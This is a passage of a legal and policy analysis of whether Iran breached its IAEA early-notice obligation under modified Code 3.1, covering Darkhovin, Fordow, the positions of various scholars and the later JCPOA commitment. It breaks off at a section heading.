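The power reactor that Iran planned at Darkhovin shows the effect on a plant that Iran had not yet declared. Iranian officials had said publicly that the government had decided to build there, so for once the IAEA did not have to prove the decision. Under the early rule, Iran already owed the IAEA preliminary design information. (In April 2007 Aghazadeh mentioned a 360-megawatt power plant, which is probably the same project.)

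In December 2007 the IAEA asked Iran for the information about the reactor. Iran held that it did not have to provide it until 180 days before the reactor received nuclear material, which was years away. Iran had little to hide, since it had publicized the project, and the first notice could have been very short. It seems to have withheld the information because sending it would have conceded that the early rule still applied.

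The IAEA's distinction between providing design information and verifying it was less useful for Darkhovin. The agency had claimed a continuing right to verify information that Iran had already provided, but Iran had provided none for this plant. A state that withholds the first notice of a new plant therefore also delays the visits, even if the two duties are legally separate. In February 2009, fourteen months after its request, the IAEA (2009) told the Board that it had still received nothing.

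## Could Iran return to the 180-day rule on its own?

Iran probably could not return to the 180-day rule on its own. Under Article 39 of its safeguards agreement, Iran and the IAEA can change the subsidiary arrangements only by agreement, and in March 2007 Iran tried to change them alone, by letter. It is much less clear how serious a breach this was. In March 2009 the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board that Iran was not meeting its subsidiary arrangements, but he doubted that keeping to the 180-day rule broke the safeguards agreement itself.

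### Did parliament have to approve the early rule?

Iran's legal defence in 2007 was that its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified the change. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor who has defended Iran's legal position in detail, points out in *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (2010) that Article 77 of Iran's constitution requires the Majlis to approve international treaties, protocols, contracts and agreements. Parliament's control over treaties wouldn't mean much if an official could agree by letter to report new plants years earlier.

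Acton replies that Iran never asked parliament to ratify the original subsidiary arrangements either. If a missing vote cancels the 2003 text, it also cancels the 1976 text, and Iran has no version of Code 3.1 to go back to. Iran could answer that its present constitution dates from 1979, so Article 77 didn't exist when the 1976 text took effect. But that answer doesn't cover Acton's other example. As the enrichment plant at Natanz grew, Iran accepted better safeguards there, which required changes to its subsidiary arrangements, and it didn't submit those changes to parliament.

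Ford (2012), a former US nonproliferation official, argues in the legal history *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* that Iran's parliament had already given the necessary approval. When it ratified the safeguards agreement, it also ratified Article 39, which lets the government and the IAEA change the subsidiary arrangements without amending the agreement. Similarly, parliaments often pass a domestic law and leave a minister to set the detailed rules.

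Even a real constitutional defect might not have freed Iran. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can escape a treaty because joining it violated the state's own law only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. According to Acton, no other state had asked its parliament to ratify subsidiary arrangements, so IAEA officials had little reason to see a problem in 2003. Iran then worked under the early rule for four years before it raised the constitutional issue.

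### A voluntary measure

Iran has since relied more on the claim that it accepted the early-notice rule voluntarily. In 2011 an Iranian official called the rule "merely a suggestion", according to the policy website South Asian Voices. In a June 2025 note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran wrote that modified Code 3.1 "does not constitute a safeguards obligation". It described the rule as a voluntary measure tied to the 2015 nuclear deal, and said it had stopped applying the rule in February 2021 because the United States had left the deal and the European parties had not kept their commitments.

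Iran is right that in 1992 the Board only called on states to adopt the early rule, and Iran broke no duty by keeping the old text until 2003. It was also free to refuse the change in February 2003, just as it had been free to stay out of the NPT. But Iran agreed to the change, and having been free to refuse a commitment does not mean it was free to drop it later.

The Additional Protocol is an example of a commitment that Iran could drop. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. According to Ford, Iran repeatedly stressed that doing so was voluntary and meant to build confidence. Because the protocol still needed ratification, Iran had a fairly good case that it could stop applying it in 2006. The early-notice rule, by contrast, needed no further step to take effect, and the IAEA recorded the old text as having ended on the date of Iran's letter, 26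 February 2003. In its 2025 note, Iran put the rule and the protocol in the same category and did not mention the 2003 letter.

Iran may also be right that its 2015 promise to apply modified Code 3.1 lapsed with the nuclear deal. If so, the two sides are back to their pre-2015 dispute over whether Iran's 2003 acceptance of the code still holds.

### Do subsidiary arrangements bind anyone?

Joyner goes further than Iran did in 2007 and argues that subsidiary arrangements may not be legally binding at all. States often make accords that create no legal duties, such as the Basel standards for banks or the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, especially when the subject is technical and the details will change. Whether an accord is binding depends on what the parties intended.

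Joyner looks for that intention in the text of Iran's agreement. The agreement took effect when Iran confirmed that it had met its constitutional requirements, and amendments must go through the same procedure, but the agreement doesn't require this for subsidiary arrangements. Joyner concludes that Iran, at least, probably meant them as guidelines. If so, Iran's only binding duty was to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, under Article 42, and it could not have breached any version of Code 3.1.

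Joyner is wrong to suppose that the Iranian negotiators had Article 77 of the present constitution in mind, because the agreement entered into force five years before that constitution. The negotiators must still have expected some formal approval at home, since the agreement itself refers to Iran's constitutional requirements.

Ford replies by listing the subjects that the safeguards agreement leaves to the subsidiary arrangements. They include how a state keeps its accounts, which records it holds, when it sends design information, how it reports losses, where the IAEA may install seals and cameras, and which points inspectors may visit. Article 60 also lets the subsidiary arrangements override the agreement's rule on which languages Iran may use in its reports, and it would be odd for a non-binding text to override a treaty.

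Andreas Persbo, a lawyer who then ran a research group on verification, reached a similar view in *Acton vs Joyner* (2010). He thought the arrangements were "part and parcel" of the agreement, which wouldn't be meaningful without them, and noted that they "enter into force", as a contract does. But he called it debatable whether Iran had kept its agreement with the IAEA.

Ford also argues that safeguards would fall apart if any government could rewrite the details at will. This argument rests partly on consequences, and a treaty can have bad consequences and still mean what Joyner thinks it means. According to Persbo, Joyner readily agrees that his reading would be worrying for safeguards. But governments don't usually set out to write a treaty that can't work.

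The agreement confines routine inspections to the strategic points specified in the subsidiary arrangements. If those arrangements were only guidelines, as Joyner reads them, Iran couldn't hold inspectors to the agreed points. This is probably the best reason to doubt that Iran intended them to be non-binding. Iran also didn't call them non-binding in 2007, when it said that the 1976 version of Code 3.1 applied. As Ford points out, Iran had adopted that version in the same way as the 2003 one.

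The scholars did not settle the matter. Joyner's *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* accuses the West and the IAEA of misreading the law and applying it inconsistently, and in November 2012 Ford was still debating the IAEA's legal standards with Joyner and Persbo.

### What Article 39 allows

If the subsidiary arrangements are binding, Article 39 of the safeguards agreement is an obstacle to Iran returning to the 180-day rule on its own. The IAEA said in its May 2007 report, which Acton quotes, that neither side can modify agreed arrangements unilaterally and that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them.

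Under Articles 54 to 58 of the Vienna Convention, one party to a two-sided treaty normally can't end or suspend it alone if the treaty has no clause allowing this. That weakens any argument from Iran that the lack of a suspension clause is not a ban on suspending. Joyner defends Iran's position but accepts this rule, so his defence depends on the arrangements not being a treaty.

The convention doesn't apply directly, because it covers treaties between states and Iran signed but never ratified it. A second convention, from 1986, covers treaties with international organisations, but it had not entered into force by 2007. Lawyers generally treat the main rules as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have ratified the conventions, so the result is probably the same.

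Suspending the 2003 text alone would have left Iran with no deadline, although Article 42 requires the subsidiary arrangements to specify one. So Iran said that it was suspending the 2003 text and reverting to the old one. But bringing back the old text is a change to the subsidiary arrangements, and Article 39 requires the IAEA's agreement for that even if Iran had some right to suspend.

Iran can lawfully end its Code 3.1 obligation on its own only by withdrawing from the NPT. Under Article 26, the safeguards agreement lasts as long as Iran is a party to the NPT, and the NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawal would have ended Code 3.1 along with the safeguards agreement itself, but with far worse political consequences.

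### Sanctions, leaks and war

The Iranian government presented its 2007 decision as a response to Security Council sanctions. International law allows a state to respond to another's wrongdoing by withholding something it owes, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) set out the usual conditions. The other side must have broken international law first, and the state may withhold only what it owes the wrongdoer. It must also call on the wrongdoer to stop, offer to negotiate, keep its response proportionate and end it once the wrong stops.

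Iran has trouble with the first two conditions. The Security Council imposed the sanctions, while Iran owes its design information to the IAEA, a separate organisation. UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so Iran would have to show that the Council had exceeded its powers. Iran called the resolution illegal, but no court has general authority to review the Council's decisions.

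Iran would have a better argument if it accused the IAEA itself. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect confidential information, and Iran's 2007 letter complained of repeated leaks. If Iran could prove the leaks, withholding sensitive information would at least be related to the wrong. Under the Commission's later articles on international organisations (2011), though, a member state should resort to countermeasures only if it has no other appropriate means. The safeguards agreement gave Iran two other means, taking any question of interpretation to the Board and asking for arbitration. Iran had also promised to withhold the information for as long as the United States and Israel threatened to attack, and the IAEA could not end those threats.

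A related rule in the law of treaties lets one party suspend a treaty if the other materially breaches it. Here too, Iran could rely on the rule only if the IAEA had committed a serious breach. The Vienna Convention also requires notice, normally of at least three months, but Iran acted at once.

The fear of attack was a more serious concern, and the agreement makes some allowance for security. Under Article 76, if Iran concludes that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on inspectors' access, the two sides must promptly make arrangements that still let the IAEA do its work. The article covers inspections, not the first notice of a new plant. But it requires security problems to be resolved by further agreement with the IAEA, and Iran could have proposed such an agreement in 2007.

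Iran has made a broader claim since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. According to the IAEA (2025), the Director General held that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". Iran's reply of September 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران*, cites the committee that drafted the model agreement. The committee recognised that a war or civil conflict might leave an agreement formally in force but not in practice. Iran adds that the IAEA itself stopped its inspections during the attacks.

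This is a reasonable argument about inspections during a war, and Iran describes the interruption as temporary. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA it would resume full safeguards when "legal and actual conditions permit it". But the committee was describing a duty that is temporarily impossible to carry out, which doesn't give a state the right to choose a different rule. Iran was not at war in 2007, so war can't explain its decision that year, and Iran doesn't claim that it does. In the same September note, Iran still attributes its rejection of the early rule to the failure of the 2015 deal.

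### What the Legal Adviser told the Board

In March 2009, the IAEA's Legal Adviser spoke to the Board about how the Secretariat classified Iran's conduct in law. A month earlier, the Director General had reported that Iran had still sent no information on the planned reactor at Darkhovin. The Legal Adviser found Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the Arak reactor inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself, and dealt separately with its failure to provide design information on Arak and Darkhovin.

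On the missing design information, he started from Articles 8 and 42 of the agreement, which contain the basic duty to provide it. He then compared Iran's 2003 letter accepting the early rule with its 2007 letter returning to the old one. Since neither side can amend or suspend the subsidiary arrangements on its own, he concluded that the early rule still applied and that Iran's failure to provide the information was "inconsistent with" its obligations under those arrangements.

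He then said that the Board should see this in context, and that it was "difficult to conclude" that providing information under the old wording was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Joyner quotes the first conclusion and argues against it, but he leaves out the second, which would have supported his case.

The Legal Adviser gave three reasons, the first being that Article 42 is broadly phrased. The words he quoted, "as early as possible", are broad, but he left out the article's requirement that the subsidiary arrangements specify the time limits. If Article 42 leaves the deadline to the subsidiary arrangements, a state that ignores the deadline has arguably broken Article 42 as well. Alternatively, Article 42 may only require the two sides to write a deadline down. The Legal Adviser didn't choose between these readings, and he should have, because the seriousness of Iran's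 breach depends on which is right.

His next reason, that the IAEA had long accepted the old text as satisfying Article 42, is stronger. The Board did not amend the safeguards agreement in 1992, and it is hard to see how the same words could require 180 days' notice that January and several years' notice that March. One could answer that "as early as possible" depends on the state, and that Iran had shown in 2003 that it could report the Arak reactor about five years before the old deadline. But then each state would owe notice at a different time, which a fixed deadline is supposed to prevent.

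Finally, he said that many states were not yet bound by anything like the early rule. In March 2009 these included more than 60 states with small quantities protocols in the old standard form, and 27 NPT members with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The figures support his view that a state can be in good standing under the NPT without the early rule. But they don't help Iran's case much, because those states had not accepted the rule and then dropped it, and they didn't have programmes like Iran's. According to South Asian Voices, the IAEA said in 2012 that Iran was the only state with "significant nuclear activities" and a comprehensive agreement that was not implementing the early rule.

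The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the safeguards agreement makes subsidiary arrangements binding, as Ford argues, then breaking them should also break the agreement, and Ford does call Iran's refusal "yet another breach" of its safeguards obligations. If they are not binding, as Joyner argues, the Legal Adviser had no basis for finding that Iran had failed to meet an obligation under them. He seems to have treated the arrangements as binding rules whose breach is less serious than a breach of the agreement. This position is workable, but he didn't explain the basis for the distinction.

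He also used the words "in itself", which limited his doubt to the case of a state that drops the early rule but does provide information 180 days before nuclear material arrives. A state that also misses the 180-day deadline, or hides a plant it never means to declare, could not rely on his opinion.

The Security Council weakened the distinction in June 2010, when it ordered Iran in resolution 1929 to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, "including through" applying modified Code 3.1. Ford argues that this order would have created a duty to apply the early rule even if Iran had been right about everything else. The resolution also made applying the rule part of complying with the agreement, which the Legal Adviser had been unwilling to do. But the Council ended the resolution as part of the 2015 deal. The Western powers and the IAEA now treat it as back in force, while Iran, Russia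 and China say it is not, so whether this separate duty still exists depends on another legal dispute.

### Article 19 and "non-compliance"

The Board can act on Iran's conduct without settling this question, because Article 19 of the safeguards agreement doesn't require it to find that Iran broke a particular rule. If the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, it may report Iran to the Security Council. Before doing so, it must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

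A plant under construction usually contains no nuclear material. A state that fails to report one has broken the early-notice rule, but it hasn't necessarily kept any material from IAEA inspectors, so it is hard to base an Article 19 finding on late notice alone. An unreported plant matters more when the IAEA already has reason to think the state has undeclared material to put in it.

The Legal Adviser told the Board that "non-compliance" has only its ordinary meaning in the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, and doesn't oblige the Board to do anything. On this view, the Board can find a state in non-compliance and still decide how to respond. Ford disagrees because, under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. He argues that the Board violated the Statute for about two years by not reporting Iran until February 2006.

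The Board's recent practice falls between the two views. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report Iran until 9 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the Board referred to the report "required" under the Statute but kept control of its timing and content. It seems to accept that it has to report, but not that it has to do so immediately.

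The Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Neither that finding nor the referral is based on Code 3.1. The resolution of June 2026 deals with Code 3.1 separately, stressing Iran's "legal obligation" to implement the early rule. It also says that the IAEA can't verify that there has been no diversion. This is because the agency lacks access to enriched uranium that Iran had declared before the 2025 attacks. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

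Article 18 lets the Board ask for design information without relying on the early rule. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can call on Iran to take that action without delay. The Board used these words in June 2026 when it told Iran to provide complete design information for its facilities. Iran could hardly answer that the information wasn't due for another few years. But the Board can only do this for a plant it knows about, so Article 18 can't replace a duty to report new ones.

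### Why nobody has ruled

Under Article 22 of the agreement, either side can send a dispute about interpretation to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and a chairman chosen by those two. If one side refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so neither Iran nor the IAEA can block a case by refusing. The tribunal's decision would be binding. Article 22 excludes findings that the Board makes under Article 19, but a dispute over whether Article 39 allows Iran to return to the 180-day rule on its own is about interpretation and should qualify.

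There is no public sign that either side ever asked for arbitration. The IAEA may have seen little to gain, since the Board already supported its reading and a tribunal might have adopted the Legal Adviser's doubts. Iran had a weak case on Article 39, and losing would have confirmed the duty it disputed. Arbitration also wouldn't have protected Iran from the Board, because Article 18 lets the Board make urgent demands while a dispute is pending. Neither side has explained its reasons, so these motives are guesses.

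Taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice instead would be difficult. Only states can be parties to its contentious cases, so the IAEA can't sue Iran there, and the NPT has no clause that sends disputes to the Court. The Board could request an advisory opinion, which would carry weight but not bind Iran.

The Board's majority and Iran still disagree. In September 2026 the EU told the Board that a state cannot unilaterally suspend modified Code 3.1, while Iran maintained that it had lawfully stopped a voluntary measure. An arbitrator would probably find that Iran had no right to revert, based on the plain words of Article 39. It is harder to predict whether the arbitrator would find a breach of the safeguards agreement or only of the subsidiary arrangements, because that depends on which half of Article 42 the arbitrator gives more weight.

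The wording of the 2003 letter could also matter. If Iran accepted the early rule without conditions, it has little basis for later calling the rule voluntary. Its case is stronger if it attached a condition or promised only to apply the rule for the time being. When Joyner wrote in 2010, Iran and the IAEA had not published the letter or Iran's subsidiary arrangements, and he acknowledged that outsiders probably couldn't reach a final judgment without them. A tribunal could have asked to see both.

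## Did the Fordow enrichment plant break the rule?

Iran broke the early rule at Fordow, its second centrifuge enrichment site, unless it had the right to go back to the 180-day rule in March 2007 and decided to build the plant after that. Iran probably had no such right. Iran and the IAEA never agreed on when Iran decided to build the plant.

### How the plant became known

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to ElBaradei that it had decided to build a new pilot enrichment plant, was already building it, and would enrich uranium there to no more than 5 percent. It promised more information "in an appropriate and due time". The letter gave so little detail that a set of US government talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, claimed only "reason to believe" that it referred to a site near Qom.

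The United States, France and Britain already knew about the site. Their intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna on 24 September. The next morning, at a G20 summit in Pittsburgh, the leaders of the three countries announced that Iran had been building a covert enrichment plant at the site for several years, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials told reporters that the three governments had been preparing the case since the summer because they believed Iran had learned that the site had been discovered. They wouldn't say how or when Iran had learned this.

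If they were right, Iran wrote the letter to disclose the plant before others did. Iran said it had given more notice than the law required. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters that states had to give six months' notice before feeding gas into a plant and that Iran had given 18. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility* that Ali Akbar Salehi, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, thought Iran could have kept quiet for another year. The two claims are consistent, because 18 months after the letter is March 2011, and 180 days before that is September 2010, a year after the letter.

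On 22 September Iran also sent the IAEA preliminary design information on the Darkhovin reactor, 21 months after the agency had asked for it. In both letters, Iran said that it was acting voluntarily, out of a wish to cooperate.

Inspectors visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October. According to the IAEA, the plant was to hold 16 cascades with about 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, the model Iran already used at Natanz. Construction was at an advanced stage. Workers had installed but not connected the mounting pads, pipes and cables, and had put up a building with transformers and water chillers. There were no centrifuges yet, and Iran said it had brought in no nuclear material. It planned to start the plant in 2011.

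US officials said that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to enrich uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran called the plant a backup that would keep enrichment going if somebody bombed Natanz.

The IAEA confirmed that the plant matched the design information Iran had provided. But Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) report in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that during the same visit, workers in one of the two halls were stripping out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where gas enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger autoclaves. Some inspectors suspected that Iran had designed the hall for weapon-grade uranium, which requires smaller feed vessels to prevent an accidental chain reaction, and was converting it before they could study it. Albright and his colleagues acknowledge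 that not everyone shared this suspicion.

The two accounts are compatible. Iran wrote its description in October, after the disclosure, and the inspectors compared it with the plant as it stood that week. If Iran had given notice when it decided to build, the inspectors could have watched the pipes being installed.

### When did Iran decide to build?

Iran said that the tunnel existed before it planned to build an enrichment plant there. In a letter of 28 October 2009, it said that threats of attack had led it to prepare protected sites, or "contingency centers", for various organisations. The atomic energy organisation asked for one as a reserve enrichment site, received Fordow in the second half of 2007, and construction of the plant then began. On this account, Iran decided to build the plant at least three months after it had renounced the early-notice rule.

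Iranian officials also argued that the size of Fordow's cascades proved that the tunnel had not been dug for centrifuges, according to a diplomat cited in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* (Crail, 2009). Each cascade at Natanz had 164 machines, but 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades at Fordow works out to about 190 each, and the diplomat said Iran had changed the number to fit the space. This is weak proof, since engineers often have to adjust a layout to fit a finished building. The change was also smaller in the end, because Iran eventually installed cascades of 174.

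The IAEA had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several member states had given it detailed design information that matched what the inspectors saw, and they alleged that design work had started in 2006. In December 2009 the IAEA reminded Iran that, by Iran's own account, the early rule was binding on it in 2006.

This evidence does not quite refute Iran's account. The images would look the same if Iran had dug the tunnel as a general shelter. The claim about 2006 is more damaging, but it concerns design work, and a government can pay for drawings before it decides to build anything. Crail reported it as a claim about construction, which would have been much closer to proof. Ford concludes from the images and the 2006 claim that Iran's date "seems to be false". He is probably right, but that evidence is not enough to show it.

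US officials said that construction began before March 2007, so Iran had broken the rule regardless of its letter that month. They gave no starting date when a reporter asked for one. An article in Common Dreams (2009) disputes their claim. It cites an intelligence source who had read the full 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' joint assessment of Iran, and said it mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site. The officials also conceded that they had reached high confidence about the plant's purpose only in 2009.

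The 2007 estimate also raises a problem for the US claim. It counted covert enrichment work as part of a weapons programme and judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran had still not restarted that programme by mid-2007. That is hard to reconcile with a secret enrichment plant already under construction. The US government said in September 2009 that the information on Fordow did not contradict the estimate, but its public explanation didn't resolve the apparent conflict. Still, the estimate is better evidence of what US analysts knew in 2007 than of what Iran had decided.

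Much stronger evidence appeared in 2018, when Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. It concerns the Amad Plan, which FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, describes as a programme of the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could deliver. Albright and colleagues report these finds:

- A planning table from the first half of 2002 schedules work on a centrifuge plant to start in September 2001 and finish in March 2004. When the authors of the table drew it up, the plant was zero percent complete, against a target of 10 percent.
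- A photograph labelled "Al Ghadir", with a number from the centrifuge project, shows buildings that match the support area at Fordow. Satellite images date it to 2004 or earlier.
- Tunnel drawings match the entrances at Fordow, and one option for the main hall has room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

If these documents are genuine, Iran planned a centrifuge plant at Fordow several years before 2007, and its story about a general shelter is false. Albright and colleagues say the archive proves this, but I would not go that far, because they rely on Israeli officials for the dates of some documents and the contents of others.

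The archive also has nothing on the years after 2003, when Iran reorganised the weapons programme. Satellite images suggest a lull in tunnelling in 2004 and 2005, and at some point the military handed the site to the atomic energy organisation. An unnamed government has since obtained what it says is a 2007 drawing of cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran made the drawing as a cover story, but the drawing would also fit a new decision by the civilian organisation. Iran may therefore have decided twice to build at Fordow, once for the military around 2001 and again between 2005 and 2007.

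### Three dates and two readings

Whether Fordow broke the rule depends on two dates. Iran accepted the early-notice rule on 26 February 2003, and on 29 March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the old one.

| When Iran decided to build | If the early rule still applied after March 2007 | If Iran could return to the 180-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 February 2003 | Probable breach | Probable breach |
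| Between 26 February 2003 and 29 March 2007 | Breach | Breach |
| After 29 March 2007 | Breach | No breach |

The middle row is the simplest case. Iran would have owed the IAEA preliminary design information at once, under a rule it accepted at the time, and changing the rule later could not make up for the missed notice.

The answer in the bottom row depends on whether Iran could go back to the 180-day rule. If it could, the questionnaire for a plant scheduled to start in 2011 was not due until July 2010 at the earliest, and Iran wrote to the IAEA more than nine months before that. If it could not, Iran was 21 to 27 months late by its own dates.

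The top row is less certain because the 180-day rule still applied when such a decision was made, so Iran owed nothing that day. But the early rule also requires information during design, construction and commissioning, and work at the site continued after February 2003. Iran's conduct supports applying the rule to projects it had already chosen. In May 2003 it reported the Arak reactor, which it had probably decided on earlier, since it was already building a plant to make the heavy water. Iran could reply that information from the later stages only updates a first notice, which it never owed, so the table says "probable". The archive is the most incriminating evidence about Fordow's purpose, but it points to the decision date for which a breach of Code 3.1 is hardest to establish.

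Acton set out the two later cases on the day of the disclosure and found a breach in both. The IAEA reasoned similarly in November, writing that even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, its failure to notify the agency until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements. The IAEA therefore did not have to prove when Iran made the decision, but its finding depended on its reading of Article 39. The US officials wanted a breach that would hold on either reading, so they had to show that Iran decided before the end of March 2007.

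### What the Board found

On 30 September, before any inspector had seen the plant, ElBaradei said publicly that Iran had violated its obligations. On 26 November he told the Board, in more careful words, that Iran's failure to give notice was "inconsistent with its obligation" (ElBaradei 2009, *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei*).

The Board adopted a resolution the next day, its first on Iran in nearly four years. Twenty-five of its 35 members voted for it, including China and Russia. Cuba, Malaysia and Venezuela voted against. Afghanistan, Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey abstained, and Azerbaijan was absent.

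The Board wrote in its resolution that Iran had built the plant "in breach of" its duty to suspend enrichment, which came from the Security Council. For the late notice, it used the IAEA's milder phrase, "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". Both statements are in the preamble, which gives the reasons for the resolution, not in the numbered paragraphs that make requests. The full text is in Ban (2009), *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General*.

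In those paragraphs the Board urged Iran to stop construction at Qom, apply modified Code 3.1, and explain the plant's purpose and the chronology of its design and construction. It also called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility.

The Board did not declare Iran in non-compliance over Fordow. It also did not say that the late notice broke the safeguards agreement itself, which the Legal Adviser had doubted in March. It did not determine when Iran decided to build the plant or say that the plant was for weapons. The Board asked the Director General to report the resolution to the Security Council, but this was not a formal referral for non-compliance. The milder wording may have helped win Russian and Chinese votes, though the resolution does not give either government's reasons.

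### How anyone could prove a decision

Iran says its atomic energy organisation asked for a site and another body allocated one, which implies that papers exist that could settle the date. If both happened in late 2007, Iran could have shown the IAEA the two letters without revealing much, since the location was already public. In October 2009 the IAEA asked to meet the project manager and the designers and to see original engineering drawings. In December it asked for access to the companies that had worked on the plant. Iran had not met these requests by 18 February 2010. It may have refused on principle, because it denied that it owed any explanation, or to protect the people involved, but a government with documents that support its account usually has reason to produce them.

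Documents from a government under suspicion are also only as reliable as the dates on them, as the 2007 cascade drawing shows. Copies held by foreign suppliers or contractors, such as invoices or drawings, are harder to tamper with.

Purchases can show that a decision was made before a certain date, but at Fordow they might not have shown which plant Iran was buying for. Inspectors found a few particles of depleted uranium on two tanks at Fordow, similar to particles found at Natanz, and Iran said it had moved the tanks from there. An order for those tanks would have looked like an ordinary purchase for a declared plant. Buying equipment made to fit one particular tunnel would be better evidence of which plant it was for.

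Satellite images date digging fairly well but reveal little about its purpose. US officials said they waited several years to go public because, early in construction, such a facility "could have multiple uses", though they claimed to have had information about Iran's intent from the start. According to Albright and colleagues, the allies had more doubt and listed Fordow as an "enigma site" whose purpose they couldn't agree on. In late 2007 one ally grew more suspicious after seeing work there, and in early 2009 the allies learned that Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges. Iran might have begun the tunnel for another purpose, so it isn't obvious which construction counts as the start of the plant.

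The best evidence came from the archive, which surfaced nine years after the disclosure through an intelligence operation. Nobody could have designed a rule that relied on such an operation.

The IAEA doesn't always need the exact date of a decision to build, however. If a state is under the early rule throughout, inspectors only have to show that it decided before it gave notice, and a half-built enrichment plant is enough to prove that. The date mattered at Fordow because Iran had changed which rule it followed in 2007. A decision is harder to prove before construction starts, because outsiders have the least evidence then.

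### Ten more plants

Iran rejected the Board's resolution, which Ahmadinejad called "illegal", and within days publicly announced that it would build as many as ten new enrichment sites, according to National Security Law Brief's *Iran Rejects IAEA Resolution* (2009).

On 2 December 2009 the IAEA asked Iran whether this was true, and whether it had already chosen locations for five of the sites, as reports claimed. If Iran had decided to build, the IAEA wanted information on the designs and the construction schedule. Iran replied on 17 December, citing its 2007 letter and the 1976 version of Code 3.1, and said it would provide the required information "if necessary".

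Under the early rule, a real decision to build ten plants would have required ten preliminary notices immediately. But Iran made the announcement in anger at the resolution, and it could have been a threat with no actual plans. Iran could have said so, and then it would not have had to give any notice. Its reply neither confirmed a decision to build nor said the announcement was only a threat.

Iran was just as careful in answering the Board's other question. On 6 November the IAEA had asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility. On 2 December Iran answered that it would inform the agency "on the existence of any other nuclear facility" in accordance with its safeguards agreement. That answer covered facilities that already existed but did not address decisions to build new ones.

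## What happened to Iran's promise after the 2015 nuclear deal?

Iran held to the 180-day rule until July 2015, when it concluded a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States and promised to apply the early rule again. The Security Council had demanded this in 2008 and 2010 (South Asian Voices), but Iran did not comply with most of the Council's demands (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). Iran stopped applying the early rule in February 2021. As worded, the promise lasts as long as Iran's safeguards agreement does, but the deal also let a party stop keeping its promises if the others broke theirs, which Iran says they did.

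### The wording of the promise

The deal's formal name is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA. The UN Security Council (2015) attached the full text to resolution 2231, which endorsed it. Under paragraph 65 of Annex I, which lists the nuclear measures, Iran "will notify the IAEA that it will fully implement the Modified Code 3.1". The same sentence gives the duration: "as long as the Safeguards Agreement remains in force". The safeguards agreement runs for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, so this promise has no end date. Many of the others do:

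| Iran's commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| No enrichment anywhere except Natanz | 15 years |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Modified Code 3.1 | As long as the safeguards agreement |

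Even without an end date, Iran's promise may still have been conditional. Under paragraph 36 of the main text, Iran could take a complaint through about five weeks of talks and, if it still saw a serious breach, "cease performing its commitments under this JCPOA in whole or in part". Iran also put on record that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so. Iran could therefore stop following the early rule if it was only a commitment under the JCPOA, but if Iran already owed early notice under its subsidiary arrangements, ending the JCPOA commitment would leave that older duty in place.

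### Early notice from 2016 to 2021

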